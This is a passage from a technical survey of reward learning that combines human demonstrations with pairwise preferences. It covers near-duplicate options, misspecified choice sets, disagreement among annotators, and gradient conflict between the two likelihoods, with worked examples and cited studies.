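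The training results are better evidence than the shrinking determinant. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the same data arrive in one round or five, so the extra shrinkage must come from additional pairs or from the approximation. Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior by treating the weights as independent, and this approximation can shrink even when the ambiguity remains. For example, if each weight has a prior variance of 1, many pairs comparing (1,1) with (0,0) determine the sum of the weights but not their difference, so the exact variance of each weight never falls below one half (treating the posterior as Gaussian). The independent approximation lets both variances fall towards zero.

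The posterior is more useful for flagging particular answers. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and used the variance of each answer's reward to detect the affected answers. This gave an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier's score. An auditor can therefore use the variance to find answers of a kind the comparisons did not cover. But the features are a network's internal activations, so an auditor cannot tell from them whether, for example, the weight on length is still uncertain.

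### Duplicates

So far, the comparison set lacked some contrast. It can also contain the same option twice. Suppose people like A and B equally, but the candidate set has two versions of B that differ by one word. Half the demonstrations are A, and each version of B accounts for a quarter. With a free reward for each candidate, MaxEnt matches these shares, so

r(A) − r(B) = log(0.50/0.25) = log 2, or about 0.69.

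When the same people compare A with either version of B, they split evenly, so Bradley–Terry gives A and both versions of B the same reward. Combining the two likelihoods with λ = 1 makes A's reward higher by ½ log 2. The fitted model then predicts that people choose A in 41 per cent of demonstrations and 59 per cent of comparisons, when both figures should be 50.

Economists know this as the *red-bus/blue-bus problem*; Gerard Debreu raised the underlying objection to Luce's rule in 1960. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half, and the bus company then adds a blue bus on the same route. The commuter would presumably still drive half the time, but Luce's rule predicts one third for each option, because independence of irrelevant alternatives fixes the odds between the car and the red bus at one to one, however many buses there are.

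Near-duplicates are hard to avoid in text, because one can reword almost any answer without changing its value to the reader. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show in *RLHF and IIA* how much near-duplicates can harm a reward model. They asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize and collected short answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. Simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on pairs with one answer from each source agreed with the annotators on about 70 per cent of test pairs. When each training query had three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5, agreement fell below 50 per cent.

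As with the buses, the three GPT-4 answers split 70 per cent of the choices, about 23 per cent each, while the one GPT-3.5 answer gets 30 per cent. The softmax therefore gives the GPT-3.5 answer a reward about 0.25 higher than each GPT-4 answer, even though it is the less popular kind.

Xu and colleagues also prove a general result for two kinds of answer. Let p be the share of people who prefer the first kind, and let a language model write K answers for each list, each of the first kind with probability ζ. For lists of three or more, the fit ranks the first kind lower if

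p < (ζ − ζ^K) / (1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K).

The right-hand side is the average share of first-kind answers in lists that contain both kinds. At K = 2 it is one half, so the majority's favourite gets the higher reward. At K = 4 and ζ = 0.8 it is 0.66, so the first kind gets the lower reward even if 60 per cent of people prefer it. The problem is worse when the language model already writes mostly popular answers, because the votes for that kind are divided among more answers.

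One remedy is to let similar options share their weight. LESS, the model of Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, divides each exponentiated reward by a measure of how crowded the option's neighbourhood is:

p(i) ∝ exp r(i) / Σ s(i,k), summing over every candidate k.

Here s(i,k) measures the similarity between the features of i and k. If s is 1 between the two versions of B and between any option and itself, and 0 otherwise, the denominator is 1 for A and 2 for each version of B. With equal rewards, the model then predicts probabilities of one half for A and one quarter for each version of B, as observed. For robot paths, Bobu and colleagues use a similarity that declines smoothly with distance.

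In a test of the prediction, people recruited online picked a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Other participants saw two extra routes on the right, and 41 per cent of them went left. For this second group, the softmax had predicted 23 per cent and LESS 47.5 per cent. With 37 people in the group, the result differs significantly from the softmax's prediction but not from that of LESS. The result lies between the two predictions, so the extra routes may have drawn some people to the right.

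Crowding also changes how much a demonstration counts as evidence. Suppose one hypothesis is that A's reward is 2 higher than C's, and another is that the two rewards are equal. If the set contains one A and one C, a demonstration of A favours the first hypothesis by a factor of 1.8. With ten copies of A and one C, a demonstration of one of the copies favours it by a factor of only 1.1. With ten copies of C and one A, the factor is 4.7. The ordinary softmax thus gives too little weight to demonstrations in crowded regions and too much to those in sparse ones.

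Bobu and colleagues saw a related instability on a real robot arm, where they had to sample the candidate paths. In a task that involved keeping a coffee mug away from a laptop, they inferred the reward from one demonstration ten times, each with a different random sample of paths. With samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, LESS gave more consistent results than softmax. The difference disappeared at 300 paths. When they pooled the demonstrations of all twelve participants, softmax was more consistent. The participants' true rewards were unknown, so these tests measure consistency and not accuracy.

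### When the assumed options are not the real ones

Reweighting duplicates still takes the list of options as given, but the person may have considered a different list. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all they noticed. If the model's options include the cheaper, larger packet, the learned reward is higher for flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

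Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by how the assumed set relates to the real one and by where the best option is. They exclude cases where the person picks something outside the assumed set, since the modeller would notice the mistake at once, which leaves five classes.

| Class | Assumed set, relative to the real choice set | Best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller, and contained in it | In both sets | 0.04 |
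| A2 | Larger, and contains it | In both sets | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly overlaps it | In both sets | −0.001 |
| B2 | Larger, and contains it | Only in the assumed set | 0.228 |
| B3 | Partly overlaps it | Only in the assumed set | 2.059 |

(There is no B1, because a smaller assumed set cannot contain an option that the real set lacks.)

The regrets come from simulations in four gridworlds of 20 × 20 squares. A robot starts in the upper left corner and has 35 steps to reach a goal in the lower right. The true reward is linear in three features: the amount of lava on each square, arrival at the goal and the time taken. The weight on the goal is known, and the other two weights have to be inferred.

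For each class and gridworld, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of real and assumed sets. The simulated person demonstrated the best path in the real set. The researchers inferred the reward once with each set and planned a path for each inferred reward. *Regret* is the true reward of the path based on the real set minus that of the path based on the assumed set. It can be negative, because the wrong set sometimes leads to a better path.

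The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The regrets in A1 and A2 are exact mirror images, and a short theorem explains why. Suppose the person would make the same choice from set X as from set Y. Let R(X) and R(Y) be the true rewards the robot earns after assuming the choice was made from X or Y, respectively. The regret is R(X) − R(Y) if X is the real set and the robot assumes Y, and R(Y) − R(X) if the sets are swapped, so the average is zero when both cases are equally likely.

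The condition holds in the A classes because the best option is in both sets and the simulated person always picks it. Under the theorem, errors in one direction cancel those in the other. A particular error may still be harmful, and a modeller who always errs in the same direction can't rely on this cancellation. The theorem also doesn't apply when the person cannot choose the best option, as in the B classes.

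The worst class, B3, can teach the robot the opposite of the person's true preference. Suppose the person can take only two paths, which cross 3 and 4 squares of lava, and chooses the one with 3. At θ = 0, the MaxEnt gradient for lava is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, which correctly penalises lava. If the modeller instead assumes the paths cross 1, 2 and 3 squares, the gradient becomes 3 − 2 = +1, which rewards lava. Because the chosen path crosses the most lava in the assumed set, no finite weight maximises the likelihood, and further training keeps raising the weight on lava.

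A B2 set also includes the path with 4 squares. The gradient is then 3 − 2.5 = +0.5, which still has the wrong sign, but the weight settles at about 0.42. Because a B2 set contains all the real options, it must include something worse than the person's choice (unless the person had no choice), and this limits the damage. In the simulations, the largest regret was 24.7 in B3 and 1.6 in B2. That single B3 case accounts for half of its class's mean of 2.059, so that figure is rough.

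In a fifth gridworld, a plausible human bias determines the person's comparison set, which was random before. People may take "goal" to mean the end of the journey and consider only paths that finish there. The learner assumes a set that also contains a path that avoids the lava but does not end at the goal. The simulated person never considers that path and demonstrates a long path through lava instead. The inferred reward is badly wrong, with a regret of 0.666.

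Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set when in doubt, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The case against B3 is convincing, but the evidence that A2 is beneficial is not, since a mean of −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 cases is indistinguishable from zero. The goal example is also a reason for caution, because the assumed set there was too large.

### When a sample of the options is enough

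A modeller who knows the real choice set may still be unable to list it. Daniel McFadden, an economist who studied how households choose where to live, showed in 1978 when a sample will do. Let D be a sampled set that includes the chosen item, and let q(D given i) be the probability of drawing D when the choice was i. If people choose by a softmax over the full set, Bayes' rule gives

P(i was chosen, given D) = exp(r(i) + log q(D given i)) / Σ exp(r(k) + log q(D given k)), where the sum is over every k in D.

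McFadden's condition is that q(D given k) is positive for every k in D, meaning that the same sample could have been drawn whichever of its members had been chosen. Under this condition, maximising the corrected likelihood recovers the right weights as the data grow. If q(D given k) is also the same for every k in D, the correction cancels and an ordinary softmax over the sample is enough. Drawing the negatives uniformly at random meets this stronger condition, but drawing them from a policy does not, so it requires the log ν correction from the previous section.

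Picking close rivals can also violate it. In the toy example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, suppose the modeller always pairs a chosen A with B, always pairs a chosen C with B, and pairs a chosen B with A or C at equal odds. A choice of A then always produces the set {A, B}, but a choice of B does so only half the time. An uncorrected fit to the {A, B} sets therefore doubles the odds of A over B and estimates the reward gap as 1.69 instead of 1. In the {B, C} sets, it halves the odds of B over C and estimates the gap as 0.31 instead of 1.

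The result depends on independence of irrelevant alternatives in the full set, so it does not prevent errors caused by duplicate alternatives. It also does not correct a choice set that was wrong before sampling began.

### When people disagree, the choice of pairs matters

If everyone shares one reward and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, the choice of pairs doesn't affect the reward learned in the long run, as long as the pairs connect all the options and each option's reward can be fitted freely. More labels for one pair only make the estimated reward gap between its two options more precise. When people disagree, there may be no single reward that reproduces all the win rates, so the fit has to compromise between pairs.

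Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out the compromise for pairs drawn uniformly at random. Setting the gradient for each option's reward to zero gives

Σ P(i beats j) = Σ σ(r(i) − r(j)), summing over the other options j.

The right-hand side increases with an option's reward, so the fit ranks options by their average win rate against all the others. This is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it.

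This ranking can differ from the majority's. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank the options A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and C every time, so its average is 0.7. The fit puts B first and predicts that A beats B 42 per cent of the time, although the true figure is 60 per cent.

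Which option ranks first depends on how often people compare B with C. If they never do, A comes first. With equal numbers of A–B and A–C comparisons, the fit ranks A and B level when there are one third as many B–C comparisons as A–B comparisons, and puts B ahead when there are more. Demonstrations by the same people would be 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B, so MaxEnt would rank A first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found a similar reversal in simulation. With two options, a policy trained on a fitted reward almost always chose the majority's favourite, but when a third was added, it almost always chose the other of the original two.

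The disagreement can also be between criteria rather than people. In Anthropic's public preference data, annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and a reward model's input does not include which criterion they used. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on each part and on both together, then tested them on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

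| Training pairs | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mixture of pairs thus sets the trade-off between the two aims, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of rewards for each answer, which is wide where the labels conflict. Scoring answers by the low end of that distribution cut the combined model's failure rate to 13.4 per cent, with a helpfulness accuracy of 66.2 per cent. But they prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons alone, because comparisons show how many people prefer an option but not how much it matters to them.

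Duplicate answers can also change the ranking. If we add three near-copies of A to the example with A, B and C and draw pairs uniformly from all six options, A's average win rate becomes 0.54 and B's becomes 0.52. A therefore overtakes B although nobody's preferences have changed. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard fit can have this problem and propose a weighted fit. They treat answers as points in a space and weight each by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer. Each pair then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. A new near-copy takes weight mostly from its original, so the weighted average win rates that determine the ranking hardly change.

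Procaccia and colleagues tried this on descriptions of Paris, with a language model playing three types of annotator who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave romance the highest reward on the original data, but gave art the highest once the data included near-copies. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards both times. They caution that the experiment does not show how common near-copies are in practice.

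The weights depend on the space the modeller chooses, which in the main experiment was a cube in a language model's embedding space. Protection from copies also does not determine which option should rank first. In the three-option example, merging the copies of A puts B back in first place, although 60 per cent of people prefer A to B.

The same dependence affects methods that select pairs to reduce labelling. A natural rule is to ask about pairs whose outcome is uncertain, because the curvature σ(x)σ(−x) is largest there. If everyone shares one reward, this gives more precision for the same number of labels. But in the example everyone prefers B to C, so a modeller following the rule would soon stop asking about that pair. Once B–C comparisons fell below a third of the number for each other pair, A would move into first place. If every pair has some labels, the modeller can restore the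 Borda ranking by weighting each pair by the inverse of how often people saw it. The Borda ranking is one of several ways to combine conflicting opinions.

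## Can the two gradients oppose each other when the data agree?

A joint fit adds the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, which can partly cancel. The gradients *conflict* when their inner product is negative, so a small step along one gradient lowers the other log-likelihood. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines conflict by the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which has the same sign as the inner product but does not depend on their lengths. At a cosine of −1, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

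Two data sets agree if a single reward maximises both likelihoods. Whether their gradients conflict depends on θ, so the gradients can point the same way even when the data disagree. Suppose people pick A over B in 80 per cent of demonstrations and 60 per cent of comparisons. No single reward gap fits both figures, but if the fit starts from equal rewards, both terms raise A's reward until A's predicted probability reaches 60 per cent.

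### Conflict without disagreement

Suppose a person demonstrates A from {A, B, C} and also prefers B to C. The ranking A, B, C explains both choices. At θ = 0, the MaxEnt gradient is (2/3, −1/3) and the Bradley–Terry gradient is (0, 1/2). Their inner product is −1/6 and their cosine is −0.45, so the gradients conflict.

This conflict doesn't prevent a perfect fit. With θ = (2t, t), the rewards of A, B and C are 2t, t and 0, and the probabilities of both choices approach 1 as t grows.

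| t | P(A from {A, B, C}) | P(B beats C) | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | −0.167 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.73 | −0.066 | −0.59 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.002 | −0.69 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.00004 | −0.70 |

The inner product is −p_B σ(−θ₂), where θ₂ is the weight on brevity, so it is negative at every finite θ. As the fit improves, both gradients shrink, but the cosine moves further below zero because it doesn't depend on their lengths. Someone who monitored only the cosine would conclude that training was getting worse.

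The two gradients conflict because B wins the pair and is also a negative in the candidate set, so the preference term raises B's reward while the demonstration term lowers it. But only reward differences matter, and B's reward can be well above C's and well below A's at the same time.

Adding the gradients is enough to handle this over a range of weights. For any λ between 2/3 and 10/3, a small step along their weighted sum at θ = 0 raises both log-likelihoods. With λ = 1, for example, the sum is (2/3, 1/6). With λ = 0.5, the first steps put B's reward slightly below C's. As A's reward grows, B's probability in the candidate set falls, the demonstration term stops lowering B's reward, and the preference term then raises it above C's.

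### The same data with different parameters

The cosine also depends on how the modeller parameterizes the reward. Suppose each candidate has its own free reward parameter instead of a reward computed from two features. At equal rewards, a MaxEnt gradient step lowers the rewards of B and C by the same amount. This leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the inner product with the Bradley–Terry gradient is zero. In the two-feature version, C's reward is fixed at zero, so lowering B's reward also lowers it relative to C's.

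A third version keeps the feature "polite" but replaces "brief" with "polite or brief". The features of A, B and C become (1,1), (0,1) and (0,0). These features can produce any reward gaps that the original features can.

| Parameters | MaxEnt gradient | Bradley–Terry gradient | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Polite" and "brief" | (2/3, −1/3) | (0, 1/2) | −0.45 |
| One free reward per candidate | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | (0, 1/2, −1/2) | 0 |
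| "Polite" and "polite or brief" | (2/3, 1/3) | (0, 1/2) | 0.45 |

All three rows describe the same choices, likelihoods and starting probabilities. The differences between them also persist away from the starting point. With free rewards, the cosine is zero because B and C have equal rewards, and at rewards of 2, 1 and 0 it is −0.26. With "polite or brief", the gradients do not conflict at any θ.

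The general formula for the inner product explains the difference:

σ(r(C) − r(B)) × Σ p_j (∇r(A) − ∇r(j)) · (∇r(B) − ∇r(C)), summing over the candidate set.

Every term depends on the overlap between candidates, which is how much a step that raises one reward also raises another. A and B share the feature "polite or brief", so raising A's reward also raises B's, by more than B's role as a negative lowers it. In a neural network, the overlap comes from shared parameters, and nobody chooses it directly. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes a related effect in direct preference optimisation (DPO), where the inner product between the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers can make their log-probabilities rise or fall together.

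If the two gradients are exactly opposite, they stay exactly opposite under any invertible change of parameters, and no small step can improve both terms. For any other angle between two nonzero gradients, some direction improves both terms.

### What concavity guarantees

Suppose one true reward θ* generated both data sets, and the modeller has the right candidate sets and the right β for each. With unlimited data, both gradients are then zero at θ*. If one β is wrong, the two gradients are zero at different points.

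The gradients may still conflict before θ reaches θ*, but for linear rewards both objectives are concave, so each gradient lies within 90 degrees of the direction to θ*. The gradients may be on opposite sides of that direction, but a small enough step along their weighted sum still moves θ closer to θ*. The sum can be zero only where both likelihoods are at their maximum. In the example with A, B and C there is no finite θ*, but both gradients have a positive inner product with (2,1) at every θ, so each contributes to the perfect fit.

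This guarantee does not hold for nonlinear rewards. For example, a model with a single parameter θ might give A a reward of θ², B a reward of θ and C a reward of zero. Large positive values of θ fit both choices almost perfectly. But with λ = 1, a fit that starts at θ = −0.5 moves to about −1.04 and stops, because the slopes of the demonstration term (−0.74) and the preference term (+0.74) cancel. There, the model gives B only a 26 per cent chance of beating C. A fit that starts at zero moves towards large positive values instead. The data agree in both cases, and whether the terms cancel depends only on the starting point.

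Yu, Kumar and colleagues accept that conflicting gradients are not harmful by themselves, but they expect trouble when the gradients also differ greatly in length and the curvature is high. The longer gradient then dominates the step. Because of the curvature, that step improves the dominant objective less, and worsens the other more, than a linear estimate from the gradients would suggest.

Sharing parameters can also help. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that a Bradley–Terry reward and a set of attribute scores improve each other when trained on one shared embedding.

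### Measurements in large models

Recent papers measure conflict in related pairs of objectives, such as imitation and reinforcement learning, or two sets of preferences. Their measurements need to be compared with the conflict expected from sampling noise alone. Near a shared optimum, the average gradients are close to zero and each batch's gradient is mostly noise, so the two objectives' gradients will have a negative inner product in about half of all batches even if the data agree perfectly.

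*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (Rao and Rachuri, 2026) provides such a baseline by applying DPO to Janus-Pro, a model that both answers questions about images and generates images. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the gradients of the two tasks had a mean cosine of −0.0001, and the cosine was negative in 47.5 per cent of batches. Single-batch gradients were noisy. Even two batches from the same task had mean cosines of only 0.040 for answering questions and 0.006 for generating images. Dividing −0.0001 by the geometric mean of those two figures roughly corrects for this noise and gives −0.006, which is still close to zero. The 1-billion-parameter version showed a slight but consistent conflict, with a mean cosine of −0.003 and a negative cosine in 79.8 per cent of batches.

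The lengths of the gradients mattered more than their directions. An image has 576 tokens, while a text answer has about 30 to 100. In the larger model, the image gradient was about 14 times as long as the text gradient. Training on questions alone raised the question-answering score by 0.263, while training on an equally weighted sum of the two objectives lowered it by 0.01.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*, interpret similar numbers differently. They report a "conflict ratio" of 0.505 between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning over 100 steps of joint training, and call the conflict persistent. But unrelated gradients would also have a ratio of about 0.5, whether it is calculated over batches or individual parameters. When they trained a separate model with each method, 44.9 per cent of parameters moved in opposite directions, slightly less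 than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Fine-tuning also moved the parameters about 30 times as far as reinforcement learning did, which is stronger evidence that the two are difficult to combine.

A near-zero cosine doesn't show that two objectives are compatible either. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on one set of preferences and then on another. Across eight runs, the mean cosine between the later and earlier objectives ranged from −0.007 to 0.028. When harmlessness followed helpfulness, the average margin by which the model favoured the more helpful answer fell by 68.8 per cent. When honesty followed instruction-following, the margin on instruction-following rose from 8.2 to 15.1. The cosines in these two runs were −0.007 and 0.004, so they were almost no help in predicting the outcome. Each is an average of only five to eight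 measurements.

The choice of parameters also affects these measurements. Bhandari and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model and trains pairs of small matrices whose products it adds to the weights. They point out that the raw LoRA parameters are not invariant to rescaling. For example, doubling one matrix in a pair and halving the other changes the gradients but leaves the model the same.

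*Reward Lightning* (2026) reports larger cosines. It trains a video generator with a preference term and an adversarial term, which uses a discriminator. Averaged over 1,000 training iterations, the cosine between the two terms' gradients was −0.14 when the reward model worked on pixels, −0.06 when it had its own backbone, and 0.41 when both terms shared a backbone and internal representation. The sign therefore depended on how the reward model represented the videos. This is further evidence that the sign is not a property of the preferences, although changing the reward model may also have changed what it rewarded.

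### Removing good negatives and limiting the scale

The most direct remedy is to drop B from the negatives because it has won a comparison. The candidate set becomes {A, C}, the MaxEnt gradient at θ = 0 becomes (1/2, 0), and its inner product with the preference gradient is zero. But this discards the evidence that the person chose A over B. If λ = 1 and training starts at θ = 0, A and B receive equal rewards throughout training.

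A preference for B over C shows only that B is better than C, so B is not necessarily a false negative. Dropping B from the candidate sets makes sense when there is separate evidence that it is as good as A. The modeller also has to treat demonstrations of B consistently. If they stay in the data while B is removed from every other candidate set, B is the demonstrated choice in every set that contains it, and the MaxEnt term pushes its reward towards infinity.

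Subtracting a penalty on the squared length of θ keeps the weights from growing without limit, but it doesn't remove the conflict. With λ = 1 and a penalty of 0.05 times the squared length, the objective in the example has its maximum at about θ = (2.43, 0.98). At that point the rewards are finite and in the right order, but the cosine between the two gradients is still −0.59.

### Gradient projection

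The method of Yu, Kumar and colleagues, PCGrad, changes the gradients themselves. When g₁ and g₂ conflict, it replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂,

which removes the part of g₁ that opposes g₂, and it does the same to g₂ using the original g₁. In the example at θ = 0, the MaxEnt gradient becomes (0.67, 0) and the Bradley–Terry gradient (0.20, 0.40). Their sum is (0.87, 0.40), compared with (0.67, 0.17) without projection. The projected step raises B faster, but both methods end with the same ranking.

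For linear rewards, projection is unnecessary because small steps along the sum of the two gradients reach the maximum of the joint objective. This also holds when the gradients are noisy. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) study a softmax model with linear scores and choose at random, at each step, whether to update on a demonstration or a preference pair. They prove that this method converges to the optimum for any weighting of the two objectives, without correcting for conflict.

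When the data disagree, projection can change the answer. Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that with two convex losses (the equivalent of concave log-likelihoods), their method reaches either the optimum or a point where the cosine between the gradients is −1. They argue that noise makes an exact −1 unlikely in practice. But with only one reward gap to fit, every conflict has a cosine of −1. In the earlier example, with 80 per cent in demonstrations and 60 per cent in comparisons, a projected fit that starts from equal rewards stops at about 60 per cent, and one that starts from 95 per cent stops at about 80 per cent. The ordinary sum with λ = 1 gives 70 per cent from either start.

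Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) raise this objection more generally in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*. Projection can stop at any point where improving one objective would worsen another, so the result depends on where training began. They instead search near the average gradient for the step that most helps whichever objective gains least. This guarantees convergence to a stationary point of the original objective if the search stays close enough to the average gradient. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) adapts this method to language models and finds that the correction can go too far towards the objective with the smaller weight, so it uses the chosen weights to limit the correction.

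A cruder rule is to discard one gradient whenever the two conflict. *GTA* (2025) does this for text classification, keeping only the reinforcement learning gradient. But the rule can leave data unused. In the A, B, C example, the gradients conflict at every θ, so a rule that always kept the preference gradient would never use the demonstration. B would rank first, and A would stay tied with C.

For neural networks the experimental evidence is mixed. Yu, Kumar and colleagues report a gain of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat more complex methods. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reached a similar conclusion for weighted sums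 on language and vision tasks, but its grid search over weights took a lot of compute. That is much less of an objection here, because two terms need only one weight, λ. *AutoScale* (2025) notes that, in theory, weighted sums cannot reach some of the best trade-offs when the set of those trade-offs is not convex, but this cannot happen with concave log-likelihoods.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the most recent case for projection in *CORD*, which trains language-model agents with a task reward and guidance from a teacher model. The gradients conflicted in 48.2 per cent of batches in one training log, again close to chance. They point out that changing a positive λ alters the size of the conflict but never its sign. Their method leaves one gradient intact and projects only the other. With the reward gradient left intact, success on simulated household tasks rose by 1.5, 15.9 and 3.9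 percentage points across three training recipes. On a shopping task, it rose by 3.6 and 3.9 points with two recipes and fell by 0.3 with the third. Each result comes from a single training seed, so the smaller differences may be noise. Rao and Rachuri used three seeds and found that PCGrad did not preserve the gain in question answering. This is unsurprising, because projection removes almost nothing when the gradients are nearly perpendicular.

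## What happens when people demonstrate one thing and prefer another?

The gradients of the two likelihoods can oppose each other even when a single reward explains all the data, but sometimes no single reward does. Suppose people demonstrate A, B and C in 60, 10 and 30 per cent of cases, while 70 per cent of judges prefer B to C. A reward that fits the demonstrations must be higher for C than for B, which contradicts the judges' preference.

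If each candidate has its own free reward, fitting MaxEnt alone reproduces the demonstrated shares, so r(B) − r(C) = log(0.1/0.3) = −1.10. Fitting Bradley–Terry alone reproduces the judges' split, so r(B) − r(C) = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

### The joint fit

The judges never saw A, so the joint fit leaves its probability at 0.6 for every λ, and B and C share the remaining 0.4. Write s for the modelled chance that B beats C. The model then gives B a share of 0.4s in the demonstrations, and the derivative of the joint objective with respect to B's reward is

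(0.1 − 0.4s) + λ(0.7 − s).

Setting this to zero gives

s = (0.1 + 0.7λ) / (0.4 + λ).

| λ | Chance that B beats C | r(B) − r(C) | Size of each weighted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | −1.10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 42% | −0.31 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 57% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 66% | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Very large | 70% | 0.85 | 0.18 |

The order of B and C flips at λ = 0.5, so changing λ from 0.4 to 0.6 reverses their ranking even if the data stay the same. At λ = 1 the model describes neither the demonstrators nor the judges well. It predicts that 23 per cent of demonstrations are B, when the true figure is 10, and that 57 per cent of judges prefer B, when the true figure is 70.

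The last column shows how the compromise arises. At λ = 1, the demonstration gradient for B's reward is −0.13 and the preference gradient is +0.13, so they cancel. If one reward could explain both data sets, both gradients would be zero at the optimum, so their size measures the disagreement. This size also depends on λ and goes to zero as λ does, so comparisons between data sets need to use the same λ. A simpler measure is the difference between the separate estimates of s, which are 25 and 70 per cent.

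Small samples can produce such a difference by chance. A standard check compares the joint fit with two separate fits, one for each data set. The separate fits always have at least as high a total log-likelihood, so the check depends on the size of the gain. With 100 demonstrations and 100 comparisons in the proportions above, the gain is 12.0, and chance alone would produce a gain at least that large about once in a million. With ten of each, the gain is 1.2, and the probability is about one in eight.

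A ranks first at every λ, so the disagreement matters only when A is unavailable or when the policy samples from the softmax.

### Why the two sources can differ

Random error cannot explain the example. Under a softmax with any positive β, people choose the better of two options more often than the worse one, so a low β brings a split closer to even but never reverses it. Something systematic has to be at work. (Near-copies of B that share its demonstrations would be enough, but suppose there are none.)

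One possible explanation is that the demonstrators lack skill. Suppose they agree with the judges and attempt B in 28 per cent of cases and C in 12 per cent. If 64 per cent of the attempts at B come out as C, the recorded shares are about 10 per cent for B and 30 per cent for C. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies demonstrators who are still learning the task. It proves that some methods can recover the reward such a person is working towards, and that in other settings no method can guarantee it. If lack of skill is the cause, the disagreement should shrink as the demonstrators practise.

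Effort has a similar effect. A demonstrator has to produce B, while a judge only looks at the result. If the extra work of producing B reduces the demonstrator's reward by 1.95 units, B goes from 0.85 ahead of C to 1.10 behind it.

Inattention can also reverse the order if people neglect some features more than others. Suppose B gains 1.95 in reward over C by being safer and loses 1.10 by being slower. A demonstrator who forgets about safety acts as if C were better by 1.10. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models this by replacing β with a list of coefficients, one per feature. It collects a first set of demonstrations without guidance, then directs people's attention to the features they neglected and collects a second set. The two sets have different coefficients but share one reward.

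Habit can also make what people do differ from what they say they prefer. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation, or she may mention toast only to impress her friends, in which case her eating cake is better evidence of what she wants.

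Annotators may also apply a standard that they would not apply to themselves. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which annotators often changed their answers when they believed that a system would learn from them, and some overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm.

### How people drive and how they want to be driven

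Many self-driving car projects learn a driving style from the user's own driving, assuming that people want a car to drive as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018). In the first session, each participant drove a 9.6-mile track with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slow car or turning at a junction. In a later session, they sat as passengers while the simulated car performed some of these tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own.

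Participants did not know that one of the styles was theirs. In pilot tests, some people recognised their own driving from its jerky steering and braking, so the researchers smoothed the recordings, changed the scenery and shuffled the order. After each task, participants rated each style on a seven-point scale for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also computed a defensiveness score from measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

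Participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of four tasks. Yet on each task, between 80 and 93 per cent preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, and between 46 and 67 per cent misidentified which style that was. The defensiveness of the preferred style had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs, while the correlation between perceived and actual own style was only 0.40.

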